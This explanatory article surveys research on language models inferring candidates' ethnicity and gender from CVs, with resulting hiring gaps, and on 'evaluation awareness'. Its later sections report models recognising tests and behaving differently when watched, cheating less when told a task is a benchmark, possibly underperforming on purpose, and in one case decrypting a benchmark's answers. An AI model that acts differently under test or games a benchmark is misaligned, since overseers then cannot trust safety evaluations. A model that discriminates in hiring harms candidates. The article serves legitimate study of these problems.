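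Tan and colleagues tested 18 models, which identified ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. To find out which clues mattered, they removed one kind at a time from the CVs. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Clues in the CV | Ethnicity (F1) | Gender (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
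| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

With the whole section removed, the model could no longer identify ethnicity or gender. Always naming the same ethnic group would score 0.10, and guessing gender at random would score about 0.50. But hiding the clues this way meant deleting everything in the section, including language skills and volunteering that an employer might have good reason to value.

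The experiment shows that the languages listed on a CV are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that removing them would hide it. In the tests on Gemini, Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so the model never received a CV that had the other clues but no languages. Only human volunteers saw CVs like that, in a separate check. Some of the other clues, such as volunteering at a mosque or practising the Indian dance Bharatanatyam, would probably have been enough to reveal ethnicity alone.

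The clues also affected hiring decisions. When models compared each variant with the original CV, the gap in win rates between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men usually ranked first, and Indian candidates ranked lowest. When models scored each CV separately, Malay women ranked lowest. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gaps.

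Some of this could reflect a judgement about skills, since a robotics club may suggest technical ability. To check, Tan and colleagues made CVs that differed only in the languages listed. All four models they tested favoured the version associated with Chinese candidates most often, although none of the advertisements called for a particular language. But the models might have treated Mandarin as useful for work in Singapore, where most people are Chinese, so this test does not prove that ethnicity itself caused the preference.

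These CVs contained deliberately stereotyped clues, so real ones may reveal less. CVs in other languages may contain additional clues. German job titles, for example, often have masculine and feminine forms, so *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) neutralised gendered wording as well as anonymising CVs before testing what a classifier could recover.

A model that can identify a characteristic might not discriminate in the expected direction, or at all. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that, across 29 models, female and Black candidates had an advantage and disabled candidates had a disadvantage. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences by race or gender in its hiring task. An employer would therefore have to test the particular model and task, which again requires knowing or inferring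 candidates' characteristics.

### Recognising a test

Developers test models before release to find out what they can do and whether they behave safely. The results are most useful if a model behaves as it would in real use, so testers often avoid saying that a task is a test. Models can frequently tell anyway, an ability called evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark. A model's score was the probability that its answers would rank a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than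 its predecessors. A similar 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

A baseline score of 0.5 is too low for the newer study because ordinary chats made up a larger share of the tests than of the real conversations. A rule that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60. The models did much better than that, so they must have used other clues.

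One of those clues seems to be how natural a conversation looks. The study lists the chosen questions for six models, and for four of them the most effective set included a question about spontaneous phrasing, informal tone and reactions to earlier replies. But writing style can also mislead models. Every model rated transcripts of real use as more real when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. Which model wrote the replies should not have affected the scores for real conversations, but it accounted for 11.25% of the variation in them.

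*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' ability to tell tests from real use grew predictably with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined. However, the models may not use this information, and the probes may have detected only exam-like wording.

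### How often models notice without being asked

A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit. For a lower limit, researchers count how often models mention unprompted that they may be being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it would prefer them to be "honest about what's happening". According to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

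By late 2026, Anthropic was also looking for signs of test awareness in models' internal numbers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how a reviewer with interpretability tools examines each test transcript and counts it if the internal evidence links awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The table includes these figures and others from the safety-testing company Apollo Research, two of them reported by the news site Forkast.

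| Model | What the researchers counted | Share of test transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Written remarks | Up to about 33% |
| GPT-5.5 (a version from during development) | Written remarks | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written remarks | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 36% |
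| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |

The two kinds of figure are not comparable, and the companies also used different tests. The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests or that it wrote about them less often. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". OpenAI found that its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

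### What recognition does to test results

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2.8% of tests (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). If it mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 9.1% of real situations (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10). The tests would then underestimate the real rate of misbehaviour by a factor of more than three.

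If the model suspected a test in 80% of real situations too, both figures would be 2.8% and the tests would be accurate. The researcher Igor Ivanov likewise argues that it is not so bad for models to expect tests all the time, as long as they cannot tell tests from real use. The shares in the table above come only from tests, so they cannot show how large the difference is.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse or less capable than it is. The model might misbehave because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences, or deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities. Recognition can also inflate scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

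Few studies measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little or no estimate of this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an independent experiment with a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and the comparison used a single task. The added line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well, which is different from a model noticing a test for itself.

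A model's remarks about tests in its reasoning may be a poor guide to these effects. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* compared about 32,000 responses from six models and found that test-like wording in a prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than such remarks did. This is a correlation, so something else about those prompts may have caused the changes.

According to the Longterm Wiki, training OpenAI's o3 against covert rule-breaking reduced it from 13% to 0.4% but raised evaluation awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%, so the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised more of the tests. If those figures cover the same tests, the extra awareness could account for at most 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement would then be real, unless the model also recognised many tests without showing it. The wiki also reports that evaluation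 awareness in Opus 4.6 was so high that Apollo could not meaningfully assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intend.

### Removing the signs of a test

Attempts to make tests less recognisable have had mixed results. The Longterm Wiki describes work by Ivanov in which models detected test scenarios with a probability of 0.90 to 0.98. Rewriting the scenarios lowered this only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Ivanov has since reported tests that models could not distinguish from real use. This result holds only for the models and methods he tried, and a later model might notice something that earlier ones missed.

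In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a small training run in which evaluation awareness increased even though his team had excluded every example that showed it. The model could still recognise the features that make a test look like one, even without remarks about tests in its training data.
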